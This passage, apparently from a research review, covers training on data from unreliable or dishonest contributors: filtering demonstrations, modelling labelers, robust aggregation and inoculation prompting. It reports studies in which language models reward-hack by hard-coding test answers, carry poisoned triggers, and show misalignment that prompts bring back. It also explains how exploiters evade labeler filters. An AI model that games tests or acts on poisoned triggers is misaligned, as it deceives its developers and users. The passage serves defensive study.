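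In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. People slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in the rest. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed. After the method removed demonstrations that contributed to failures, the policy succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Filters that favoured smooth, consistent demonstrations kept the sliding ones, because the people who slid the bin moved more uniformly.

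The method can therefore remove a bad strategy even when most demonstrators use it, which the methods based on consistency can't do. But the result depends on how the developer defines success. If a run at the locked gate counts as a success whenever the character reaches the exit, the glitch recordings will get high scores, and the filter may remove people who looked for the key but didn't find it. Khalifa and colleagues' filter kept o4-mini's hacks for the same reason.

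The newest of these methods is faster but doesn't target cheating. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for demonstrations of other tasks that could help a robot learn a new one. It chooses those on which an existing policy makes errors similar to its errors on the new task. Its success rates were comparable to those of methods that train on the candidate demonstrations, and it took about as long as a simple similarity search.

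### The cost of lost data

Filtering can hurt a model even when everything it removes is worse than what it keeps. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating people on its official online ladder. It used only players rated above 3500, roughly the top fifth, and also tried stricter filters. It measured how often each agent beat one of the game's stronger built-in opponents.

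| Main training data | Recordings | Further training | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
| Players above 6000 | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
| Players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins by players above 6200 | 89% |

The strictest filter kept only victories by excellent players and produced the worst agent. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of games. The stricter filters kept only about 2% and 1% of the recordings. In another experiment, an agent trained on 10% of the recordings did almost as well as one trained on all of them, but agents trained on smaller samples did much worse. The researchers trained only one agent for each setting, but differences of 20 or 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

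The best agent learned from everything first and then from a small selection of the best games. This order also suits a developer who worries about exploits, because people can inspect 20,000 recordings far more thoroughly than three million. But the selection must exclude exploiters, which choosing winners doesn't do. It must also include honest play in the places where the exploit works, such as the cave with the gold glitch, or the policy will have none to copy there in the second stage.

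How much data a developer can remove without hurting performance depends on the task. Agia and colleagues studied three simulated robot tasks, each with 300 demonstrations by people of varying skill. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On another task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, including those the dataset's creators had rated as low quality. Clumsy demonstrations can show a robot how to recover from mistakes, which expert ones rarely do.

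### Exploiters who adapt

People who know about a filter can stay just below its limit. In the earlier example, each troll gives ten labels and the rule removes anyone with five flags. Of 100 trolls who flip 80% of their labels, only two or three escape, leaving about 13 wrong labels in the data. Of 100 who flip 20%, about 91 escape, leaving about 166 wrong labels, more than twelve times as many.

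Twenty dishonest labelers may be enough to matter if they all choose the same topic. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, 100 bad votes made a model repeat false financial news, and 200 made it write insecure code. Twenty labelers could supply 200 bad votes between them while lying only about that topic, and they could keep their rate of flags low by labeling other topics honestly. A developer should therefore count flags by topic as well as by person.

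Exploiters can also divide their work among several accounts. If each account supplies only one label, evidence can't be combined across a person's labels, and each example has to be judged separately, which was right 27% of the time. The trade in false accounts on training platforms makes this practical for paid work too. Dasgupta expects attackers to change their methods once they notice that their demonstrations have stopped working, and suggests treating the problem as a game between attacker and learner.

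None of these experiments included people trying to get past the filter. The simulated trolls followed fixed rules, and the deliberate failures in Sojib and Begum's study came from someone who wasn't trying to hide them. Detection rates are therefore likely to be lower for determined exploiters.

### Hidden test questions and screening

Developers can also check people while they work by mixing in questions with known answers, as Ju and colleagues did with their crowdworkers, though a single hidden question is a crude test.

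Suppose each question has two possible answers and honest workers choose the right one 95% of the time. The table shows how often different workers would pass.

| Worker | Right answers | Pass 1 of 1 | Pass at least 4 of 5 | Pass at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Flips a fifth of the answers | 80% | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 19% | 5% |
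| Flips four fifths of the answers | 20% | 20% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

Screening workers with ten test questions removes nearly all random clickers and almost no honest workers. It is much less effective against someone who lies a fifth of the time, and useless against someone who lies only about a topic the questions don't cover. A worker who pastes every question into a chatbot will also pass if the chatbot answers correctly.

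Test questions for catching dishonest labelers need clear answers, so they are less useful when the real task is a matter of taste. If honest labelers split 55 to 45 between two replies, neither choice shows that a labeler is lying, so the developer has to test labelers on easier comparisons.

Screening prevents bad answers by checking people before they contribute any data. Ju and colleagues used five conversations as an entrance test. Such tests measure whether people can do the work, but not whether they will keep doing it honestly, and someone can pass and then hand the account to another person. Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk that a history of approved work doesn't guarantee much either.

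Ordinary users who vote on a chatbot's replies take no entrance test. A developer could instead leave a new account's votes out of training until there are enough of them to judge. This would make running many false accounts slower and more expensive, but it would also delay feedback from honest newcomers and exclude people who vote only occasionally.

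## Does modelling each contributor work better than removing some?

Modelling contributors works better than removing them when the dishonest ones are consistently wrong, because a developer can reverse their answers and use them as evidence. It has no advantage when people answer at random, and it can backfire with exploiters because their behaviour may look more skilful than that of honest beginners. A developer can also keep all the data, mark the exploits in it, and ask the trained model for honest behaviour. This often works, but similar prompts can bring the exploit back.

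### Why a consistent liar is useful

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each say which of two replies, A or B, is better. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 60% and Cal only 20%. Ana says A, while Ben and Cal say B, so a majority vote picks B.

If A is better, the probability of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012. If A and B were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds are now 24 to 1 for A. Cal's vote for B is evidence for A because Cal is usually wrong.

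The table shows how often a group of five labelers gets the wrong answer when four are each right 90% of the time and the fifth's accuracy varies. In the middle column, the developer removes the fifth labeler and settles ties with a coin toss. In the last column, the developer knows everyone's accuracy and weights the votes accordingly.

| Fifth labeler is right | Majority vote of all five | Fifth labeler removed | Votes weighted by accuracy |
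|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

Removing a labeler who usually lies helps, but weighting helps more. Removing a labeler who lies only a fifth of the time makes the result worse, because most of that labeler's answers are right.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate each labeler is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate labelers' accuracy and the right answers together. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes their method as one of the earliest attempts to calculate reliability explicitly.

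The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each labeler's accuracy from how often they agree with that guess, then uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each answer, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Cal. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the group of five with a labeler who is right 20% of the time, comparing everyone with the majority vote would give an estimated accuracy of 90% for the four honest labelers and 24% for the liar. These estimates are already close to the truth, and the next round starts from better answers.

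The full version replaces the single accuracy with a table of error rates. Let C_j(t, k) be the probability that labeler j says k when the right answer is t, and let π(t) be how common answer t is overall. The two steps are then:

probability that t is right ∝ π(t) × C_1(t, answer of labeler 1) × C_2(t, answer of labeler 2) × …

C_j(t, k) = total probability of t on the questions where j said k / total probability of t on all of j's questions

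The table of error rates matters for people who habitually favour one answer. Someone who marks every message as safe is right about all the safe messages and wrong about all the harmful ones. Because this person is equally likely to answer "safe" whether a message is safe or harmful, the method gives that answer no weight.

### Diligent trolls and lazy trolls

Ilagan (2023) used a model of this kind in *Learning to love diligent trolls* to show that dishonest labelers can do less harm when they lie more consistently. Ilagan took 200 messages from a real dataset on chatbot safety and simulated all the users who labeled them. Each message received labels from five users drawn at random from a pool of 50. Honest users made mistakes 5% of the time. Trolls made up either 50% or 90% of the pool and corrupted 80% or 95% of their labels. "Diligent" trolls flipped those labels, while "lazy" trolls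 replaced them with random ones.

When 90% of users were diligent trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the model still recovered the right labels with high accuracy, while a majority vote would be right only about 2% of the time. With the same number of lazy trolls, the model was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

A troll who flips 95% of labels is as informative as an honest user who is right 95% of the time. A lazy troll who randomises 95% of labels is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With 45 lazy trolls among 50 users, about 58% of the messages would get no label from an honest user.

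The votes alone can't show which group is honest, because a model that swaps the honest users with the liars, and the safe messages with the unsafe ones, fits the votes equally well. Ilagan settles this by assuming that most messages are safe, since any decent chatbot should produce safe replies more than half the time. The assumption could fail in a small batch, or if trolls choose the messages and submit mostly harmful ones, as SafetyMix's gaslight trolls do.

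A developer can't make that assumption about comparisons between two replies, because neither position on the screen usually holds the better reply. The developer would need something else to identify the honest group, such as questions with known answers or good reason to believe that most labelers are honest.

Ilagan didn't compare the method with the filters of Ju and colleagues, so this study doesn't show whether modelling works better than removal. Ilagan's method needs no neural network to clean the labels, but each user has to label about 20 messages, roughly five times as many as those filters would need. It also can't use labels from people who give the same label every time, so in practice it has to remove trolls who mark everything as safe.

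### Why skill is not honesty

Demonstrations are harder to model, because two people rarely face exactly the same situation and there may be many possible actions. Beliaev and colleagues deal with this in a method called ILEED by estimating how skilled each demonstrator is in each kind of situation. The method describes a situation s by a list of numbers f(s), for the skills it requires, and demonstrator i by a matching list ω_i, for how good that person is at each skill. The person's skill in that situation is:

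ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method then assumes that the person takes action a with probability:

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) × π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / number of actions

where π* is the best policy. If there are four actions and a perfect player would always take the same one, someone with a skill of 0.6 takes it 70% of the time.

ILEED estimates the best policy and everyone's skills together, by finding the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. It can therefore learn to wash dishes from one person and to vacuum from another, without anyone rating either. If it gave everyone a skill of 1, it would be the same as behaviour cloning.

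Beliaev and colleagues tested a method that models each contributor, using artificial demonstrators in grid worlds and people's demonstrations of robot control and chess endgames. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings and improved the final reward by 7% on average and by up to 60%.

Those demonstrators differed in skill, but they weren't exploiters. Suppose a confusing level has ten possible actions, one of which is pushing through the wall. Honest players are lost and try all ten equally often, while 5% of players always push through the wall. Plain imitation would push through the wall 14.5% of the time. In ILEED's model, the most probable explanation is that the wall-pushers are perfect players and everyone else is guessing, so the policy it learns would always push through the wall.

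This happens because ILEED infers skill from consistency. A developer who inferred skill from scores would make the same mistake more directly, because players who use the glitch finish fastest. Beliaev and colleagues proved that only the right policy fits the data under certain conditions, but their proof assumes that weak demonstrators err at random.

Skill in this model can't fall below zero, so ILEED can ignore a demonstrator but can't reverse their choices. Reversing them would also be less useful here than for comparisons, because knowing which of two replies is worse identifies the better one, while knowing that one of ten actions is wrong still leaves nine others.

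### Labelers to trust, ignore or reverse

For preferences, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α to the Bradley-Terry model for each labeler:

probability that labeler k prefers clip i to clip j = σ(α_k × (score of i − score of j))

If clip i scores two points higher than the other clip, a labeler with a trust of 1 prefers it 88% of the time, a labeler with a trust of 0 prefers it 50% of the time, and a labeler with a trust of −1 prefers it 12% of the time. Training fits the reward model and the trust values together. The labelers don't need to judge the same clips, because training fits a single reward model to all their answers.

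Reversing all the scores and trust values together leaves every probability unchanged, so this method has the same ambiguity as Ilagan's. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by starting every clip's score at zero and trusting everyone equally. The first training step then works like a vote, so the larger group sets the direction. They compared this with starting from large random scores, in 200 runs for each mix of simulated labelers. The table shows how often the reward model's scores ended up in the right direction.

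| Simulated labelers | Large random start | Start at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

Smaller random scores, about the size developers normally use, still gave the right direction at least 92% of the time when most labelers were reliable. In tests with ten labelers, starting at zero worked about 99% of the time when reliable labelers outnumbered reversed ones. Random labelers made little difference unless the numbers of reliable and reversed labelers were close.

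The researchers then trained simulated robots with four simulated labelers, one of whom always gave the opposite answer. On a task called Sweep-Into, their method reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME, which screens for individual bad labels, reached about half the success rate of their method. PEBBLE, which treats all labelers as equally reliable, stayed near zero.

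Another task had two reliable labelers, two random ones, and a fifth whose behavior the researchers varied. After 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 when the fifth labeler always lied and 263 when the fifth answered at random, but this advantage disappeared with more feedback. The method gave a labeler who lied only some of the time a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so it mostly ignored that person's answers.

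### Results with real labelers

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's approach on real people's judgements of chatbot replies. One of the datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers. The paper's method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first estimates each labeler's reliability and the most probable answer to each comparison. It then gives comparisons more weight in training when reliable labelers agree on them. Comparisons that split those labelers evenly still get a weight of one half.

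RGPO was added to three methods of training on preferences, and the resulting models were tested on two automatic benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of older versions of GPT-4. When Llama-3-8B was trained on MultiPref with DPO, adding RGPO raised its win rate on the harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain on MultiPref was on the other benchmark, where adding RGPO to SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 69% to 85%. Most other gains on MultiPref were a few points or less, and two results got slightly worse.

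RGPO also did better than simply dropping the comparisons labelers were least confident about, which gave Llama a win rate of 45.2% on Arena-Hard. But RGPO also removes data, because it discards comparisons it classifies as ties. It classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every labeler had an equal vote. Some of its advantage may come from discarding the right comparisons.

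These labelers gave inconsistent answers, but nobody identified any as dishonest. The average reliability on MultiPref was 0.65, which partly reflects honest disagreement about which reply was more helpful. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few examples, so banning everyone with a low score would exclude many newcomers.

### What these methods need to know about people

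Modelling contributors requires knowing which answers came from the same person, which many public datasets don't record. HelpSteer2, the other dataset that Huang and colleagues used, has no labeler identities, so they treated all judgements listed in the same position in each record as one person's. RGPO still helped on average. Its largest gain came on this dataset, where Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard with SimPO rose from 6% to 26%, although the model had scored 37% before any preference training. Scoring of replies also differed between the six positions. But if several people share a position, a liar's answers get mixed with honest ones. Shared and false accounts on labelling platforms cause the same problem even when a dataset records account names.

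A single reliability score per person also fails against someone who lies about only one topic. Suppose a labeler gives 1,000 answers, is right 95% of the time on 900 of them, and always lies on the other 100, which are all about one topic. Their honest answers raise their overall accuracy to 85.5%, so the method treats each lie as evidence of about 6 to 1 for the wrong answer. Two such liars would outweigh an honest labeler who is right 95% of the time.

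Estimating each labeler's reliability separately for each topic would catch these liars if most labelers on that topic were honest. If most were liars, the method would trust them and reverse the honest labelers' labels.

Some methods estimate reliability during training instead. Erskine and colleagues update these estimates as feedback on an agent's actions comes in, and request feedback on the actions whose quality is most uncertain. Their agents learned faster in most tests, but the researchers simulated all the feedback.

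### Marking data instead of removing it

A developer who can identify exploits can label them and keep them in the training data. In the locked-gate example, the developer might label the 50 recordings that use the wall "glitch" and the other 950 "no glitch". Behaviour cloning then learns separate probabilities for each label. When the developer asks for "no glitch", the policy should look for the key, but it can still use what it learned from the 50 glitch games about the rest of the dungeon.

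Marking handles exploits that the checker misses no better than removal does. If the checker misses 5 of the 50 glitch games, these make up 0.5% of the games marked "no glitch", the same share that would remain after removal. But marking keeps an honest game in the training data even if the checker marks it "glitch" by mistake. With either method, the policy still needs honest examples from the places where the exploit works.

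The mark can also describe the source, such as a player's name or how carefully someone checked the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training data by the quality of the oversight behind it, then asks the model to behave as if under stronger oversight. Its two experiments were small and meant only as a proof of concept.

### Inoculation prompting

Marking each exploit requires finding it first, whereas inoculation prompting needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour. In the training prompts, the developer tells the model to behave that way, for example with "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

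The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the exploit less surprising. If a model gives an exploit a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy penalty for it is 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the penalty falls to 0.1, so training should do little to change how the model behaves when the instruction is absent.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed this with maths answers, half rewritten in Spanish and half in French. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the mixture replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the fine-tuned model reliably replied in French.

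The researchers also tried this without marking individual examples. They used 12,000 programming examples, half of which contained insecure code and a trigger phrase. In every example, they told the model that it was malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. This instruction didn't name the trigger or identify the bad examples, but it largely stopped the trigger from causing wider misbehaviour.

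In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested exploits more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. When half of the examples were honest, all four instructions had this effect.

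In one experiment with human demonstrators, the researchers trained a model on about 24,000 Reddit replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. They tested five instructions that asked for a mean or harassing reply during training. Four of these made the model less toxic afterwards than adding a safety instruction only after training.

The wording of the instruction matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with wrong answers. Instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more were usually better at preventing the behaviour, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they applied the instructions to clean data, which matters when most of a dataset is honest. But the developer has to know about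 the exploit in advance, and early results suggested that longer training can weaken the effect.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) says earlier work at Anthropic found that the method reduced the wider misbehaviour that reward hacking causes by 75% to 90%, a figure that doesn't measure the hacking itself.

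### Mixed results in reinforcement learning

During training on the Countdown-Code puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues added a hint that the test would pass perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of attempts with the hint and almost never without it.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a flawed check that let the model define its own test. The model found this exploit without demonstrations. The table gives the range of results across four prompts, one of which forbade hacking.

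| Training method | Attempts that hacked | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 37–43% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 39–42% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

Persona-preserving regularisation, the researchers' own method, trains the model under one prompt and penalises changes to its behaviour under the default prompt. The original model never hacked, so preserving its default behaviour also kept it from hacking. Like the ordinary KL penalty, the method would tend to preserve an exploit the model had already inherited.

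Zhao and colleagues also suggest why some behaviours stay tied to the training prompt and others spread. They fine-tuned 120 models and compared the internal activity under each training prompt with that under the default prompt. The more the two differed, the less the learned behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. An inoculation instruction that changes this activity only slightly may therefore fail to contain an exploit. This could explain the difference from the Countdown-Code result, but the two studies also used different tasks and instructions.

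### How the exploit comes back

An inoculated model can still produce the unwanted behaviour, and users may trigger it by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a constructed dataset of 3,090 examples. In 90 of them, about 3%, the question asked for an unusual answer format and the answer fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

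The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them named Hitler almost every time they were given the instruction and almost never without it. These nine also named him fairly often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and some did when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" A different inoculation instruction worked better, and the behaviour returned only with prompts very close to that instruction.

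In another experiment, training a model on its own outputs led to less misalignment than training it on another model's. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction. When later tests on other subjects included the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Milder and opposite versions of the instruction had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

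Leaving bad examples unmarked doesn't avoid the problem, because a model can pick up cues from the examples themselves. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip.

Two other papers suggest how a developer could look for such triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity is closer to what the inoculation prompt produces. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked bad data with a special token and found that English synonyms for the token often still brought out misaligned behaviour.

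### Marks that users can't type

Africa and Holmes tried to close this gap by replacing the English instruction with a new token that the developer deletes before release. They first taught an otherwise unchanged model the token's meaning, using matched answers with and without the unwanted behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model with the token in place of the instruction.

In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, Qwen3.6-27B was trained with a version of ordinary inoculation and then gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English instruction was typed. After training with the new token, the same instruction led to misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. The method also worked on reward hacking but failed to prevent flattery and harassment. On OLMo, one of the three models, it weakened the useful behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. An attacker with access to the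 model's weights could still recover much of the bad behaviour on Gemma and some of it on OLMo.

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a removable add-on, which they train to misbehave, attach while the main model learns the task, and then discard. The add-on produced fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for behaviours that no prompt could bring out, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse it. Across nine tests, however, stronger suppression usually came with some loss of the desired behaviour.

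Africa and Holmes also compared their token with GRAFT, a method that stores what a model learns from flagged examples in separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. On programming problems, Gemma hard-coded answers 2.3% of the time after GRAFT and 5.4% after training with the token. But it wrote correct code for only 32% of problems after GRAFT, compared with 63% with the token.

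## What can robust aggregation guarantee, and what does it do to legitimate minorities?

Robust aggregation limits how much harm a bounded share of bad input can do. It needs no trusted data when honest people are a clear majority, and with a small trusted sample it can work even when they are a minority. But an exploiter and a sincere person with unusual views can give the same answers, so a rule that reduces the influence of exploiters also reduces that of dissenting groups.

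### Why a median resists extreme reports

Suppose nine labelers score the clip in which the player slips through the wall. Seven are honest and give it 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 35 points. Two exploiters each give it 100. The honest scores alone have a mean of 22 and a median of 20. With the exploiters included, the mean rises to 39 and the median to 25. If the scale had no upper limit and the exploiters each gave 1,000 points, the mean would be 239, but the median would still be 25.

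Exploiters cannot push the median outside the range of the honest scores. If a share e of the labelers give extremely high scores, the median is higher than a fraction 0.5/(1 − e) of the honest scores.

| Dishonest share | Where the median can land among the honest scores |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44th to 56th percentile |
| 25% | 33rd to 67th percentile |
| 40% | 17th to 83rd percentile |
| 50% or more | Anywhere, or outside them |

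How much this protects depends on how closely honest people agree. If they nearly agree, even the 17th and 83rd percentiles are close together. If half of them score the clip near 20 and half near 80, a few exploiters can move the median from one group's scores to the other's.

For a single comparison, the median of the labelers' yes-or-no votes is the majority answer, so taking the median adds nothing. To use medians in preference learning, a developer needs a number for each labeler, such as how much that person values speed, estimated from many of their comparisons.

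### Why half is the limit

Now suppose five of ten labelers are exploiters. The honest scores cluster around 20, and the exploiters' scores form the same pattern around 80. If the honest group were the one around 80, the developer would see the same ten scores. A symmetric rule, which treats all labelers alike, gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses this argument to explain why accurate estimation seems impossible once half of the data is dishonest. Methods that estimate each labeler's reliability have the same limit.

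One way around the limit is to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This works whatever the dishonest data looks like, because data that resembles the honest data can't shift the answer far, and the algorithm can separate very different data into its own cluster. When the honest share α is half or less, the error in estimating an average is at most about σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data. This bound is about 2σ when 25% of the data is honest and 5σ when 4% is.

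### What a small trusted sample adds

A developer with some trusted data can use it to pick the right answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted examples needed to be proportional to log(m) for a list of m candidates, so doubling the list adds only a few more.

The trusted examples must come from the same situations as the honest data, and they may miss the situations where exploits happen. In the gold glitch example, honest players visited the cave in 1% of their games. The chance that 100 trusted games include no visit is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Without a visit, the sample can't help the developer choose between two candidates that differ only in the cave.

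*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies a similar idea to crowds that rate items, such as students grading one another's work. A share α of the raters is reliable. The rest may lie and collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The developer also rates a few items.

Each rater sees only a small part of the collection, so the method first estimates the missing ratings from a few patterns that explain the existing ratings. Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large group. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large, and the method uses the developer's own ratings to choose which one to trust. It also limits how many items each rater can place at the top. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them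 to a tenth.

If the developer wants to keep the best share β of the items, the average quality of the chosen set will, with 99% probability, be within ε of the best possible. This requires roughly the following amount of work, leaving out constants and a logarithm:

ratings per worker: 1/(β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the developer: 1/(β × ε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd. Halving the reliable share multiplies the work per rater by eight but hardly changes the developer's work. The first formula is impractical, though. If 30% of raters are reliable and the developer wants the best 10% of items with ε = 0.1, it gives 3.7 million ratings per rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say this requirement is probably higher than necessary.

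The guarantee also relies on two conditions that chatbot feedback may not meet. First, the developer must assign items to raters at random, which stops exploiters from gathering on one topic. Chatbot users choose their own prompts. Second, reliable raters must rank the items roughly as the developer would, so someone who sincerely disagrees with the developer counts as unreliable.

Later work has extended these results but has not turned them into a method for training chatbots. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner with some trusted data can learn simple threshold rules even if most crowdworkers are adversarial. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced lists in which even the best answer could have a large error.

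### Guarantees for training on comparisons

Several recent papers give guarantees for preference learning itself. Two measure harm as regret, the system's total shortfall relative to the best policy while it learns.

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) let an adversary see each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, with at most C flips in total. A flip does the most damage where the system has little other data, so their method gives less weight to unfamiliar comparisons and sets each weight before the label arrives. Their bound on the regret caused by the flips grows in proportion to C, and is five times as large if the developer cares about the worst fifth of outcomes instead of the average.

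The developer has to supply an upper limit on C. Giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons also slows learning from honest people who are the only ones to comment on a topic.

Ni and Lai tested the method with simulated comparisons on a small problem with nine choices and four outcomes. With 20 flips in 6,000 rounds, its average regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, depending on the attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 without the weights. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret, but with enough flips its margin of error no longer reliably contained the true reward.

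Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources of labels, which could be people or other models. Each source may depart from the ideal answers in any pattern, but its total deviation over K rounds can't exceed a limit ω. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their method's regret in the simplest case is at most:

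√(K/M) + ω

Over 10,000 rounds with ω = 10, this gives 60 for four sources and 20 for 100 sources. Extra sources average out random errors but do not reduce ω. Provably, no method can avoid this loss in general. In one constructed case, pooling all the labels as if they were honest leads to a loss of about ω√K, or 1,000 in this example.

The limit ω applies to each source separately, so the guarantee helps little against even one persistent liar. A labeler who always reverses an 80% preference is off by 0.6 in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, the error adds up to 6,000, and the bound then allows the system to do badly most of the time. Shi and colleagues support their method with proofs but not with experiments on large models.

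*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* studies an adversary who can flip any K labels in a fixed dataset. It mainly considers simple policies that learn one weight for each feature of a reply. For these policies, a flip's effect on the direction of training depends only on how different the two replies being compared are. The developer can therefore calculate each comparison's potential effect in advance and remove the K comparisons with the largest effects, without knowing which ones are dishonest.

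A drawback of this defence is that most of the comparisons it removes may be honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comparisons have an impact of 1, the others have an impact of 0.2, and the adversary flips 50 labels. Without the defence, the flips can shift the average training signal by at most 0.05. Removing the 50 comparisons with the most impact reduces the effect of any remaining flips to about 0.01, but the removal itself could shift the signal by up to 0.06.

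The paper's general formula would therefore guarantee a total shift of at most about 0.07, which is weaker than the guarantee with no defence. The actual loss can be much smaller if the removed comparisons resemble the rest. In experiments with three public preference datasets, removal helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. These experiments used simple or small policies, so they don't show how well the method works on a large language model.

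### Labelers who exaggerate

Some labelers misreport their preferences to make the model suit them better, not to damage it. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example that can be applied to two styles of chatbot reply. Style A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for humour. Style B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for humour. Dana values only detail and Hugo values only humour. If both are honest, A has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. If Dana pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. Dana's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Hugo's falls from 0.5 to 0.

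Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labelers, a fully strategyproof method, under which no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences, can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, if a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, one voter must decide everything.

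Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite style, and all like one other style almost as much. Choosing the shared style gives a total benefit of nearly 10. If one labeler decides, they pick their own favourite, and the total is about 1.

Their remedy leaves labelers a small incentive to misreport. It estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and picks the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the estimation errors. Suppose Dana, one of many labelers, likes detail. If the median value of detail is positive, the model already provides as much detail as it can, so she has nothing to gain by exaggerating. If the median is negative, her value is already above it, so exaggerating doesn't move it.

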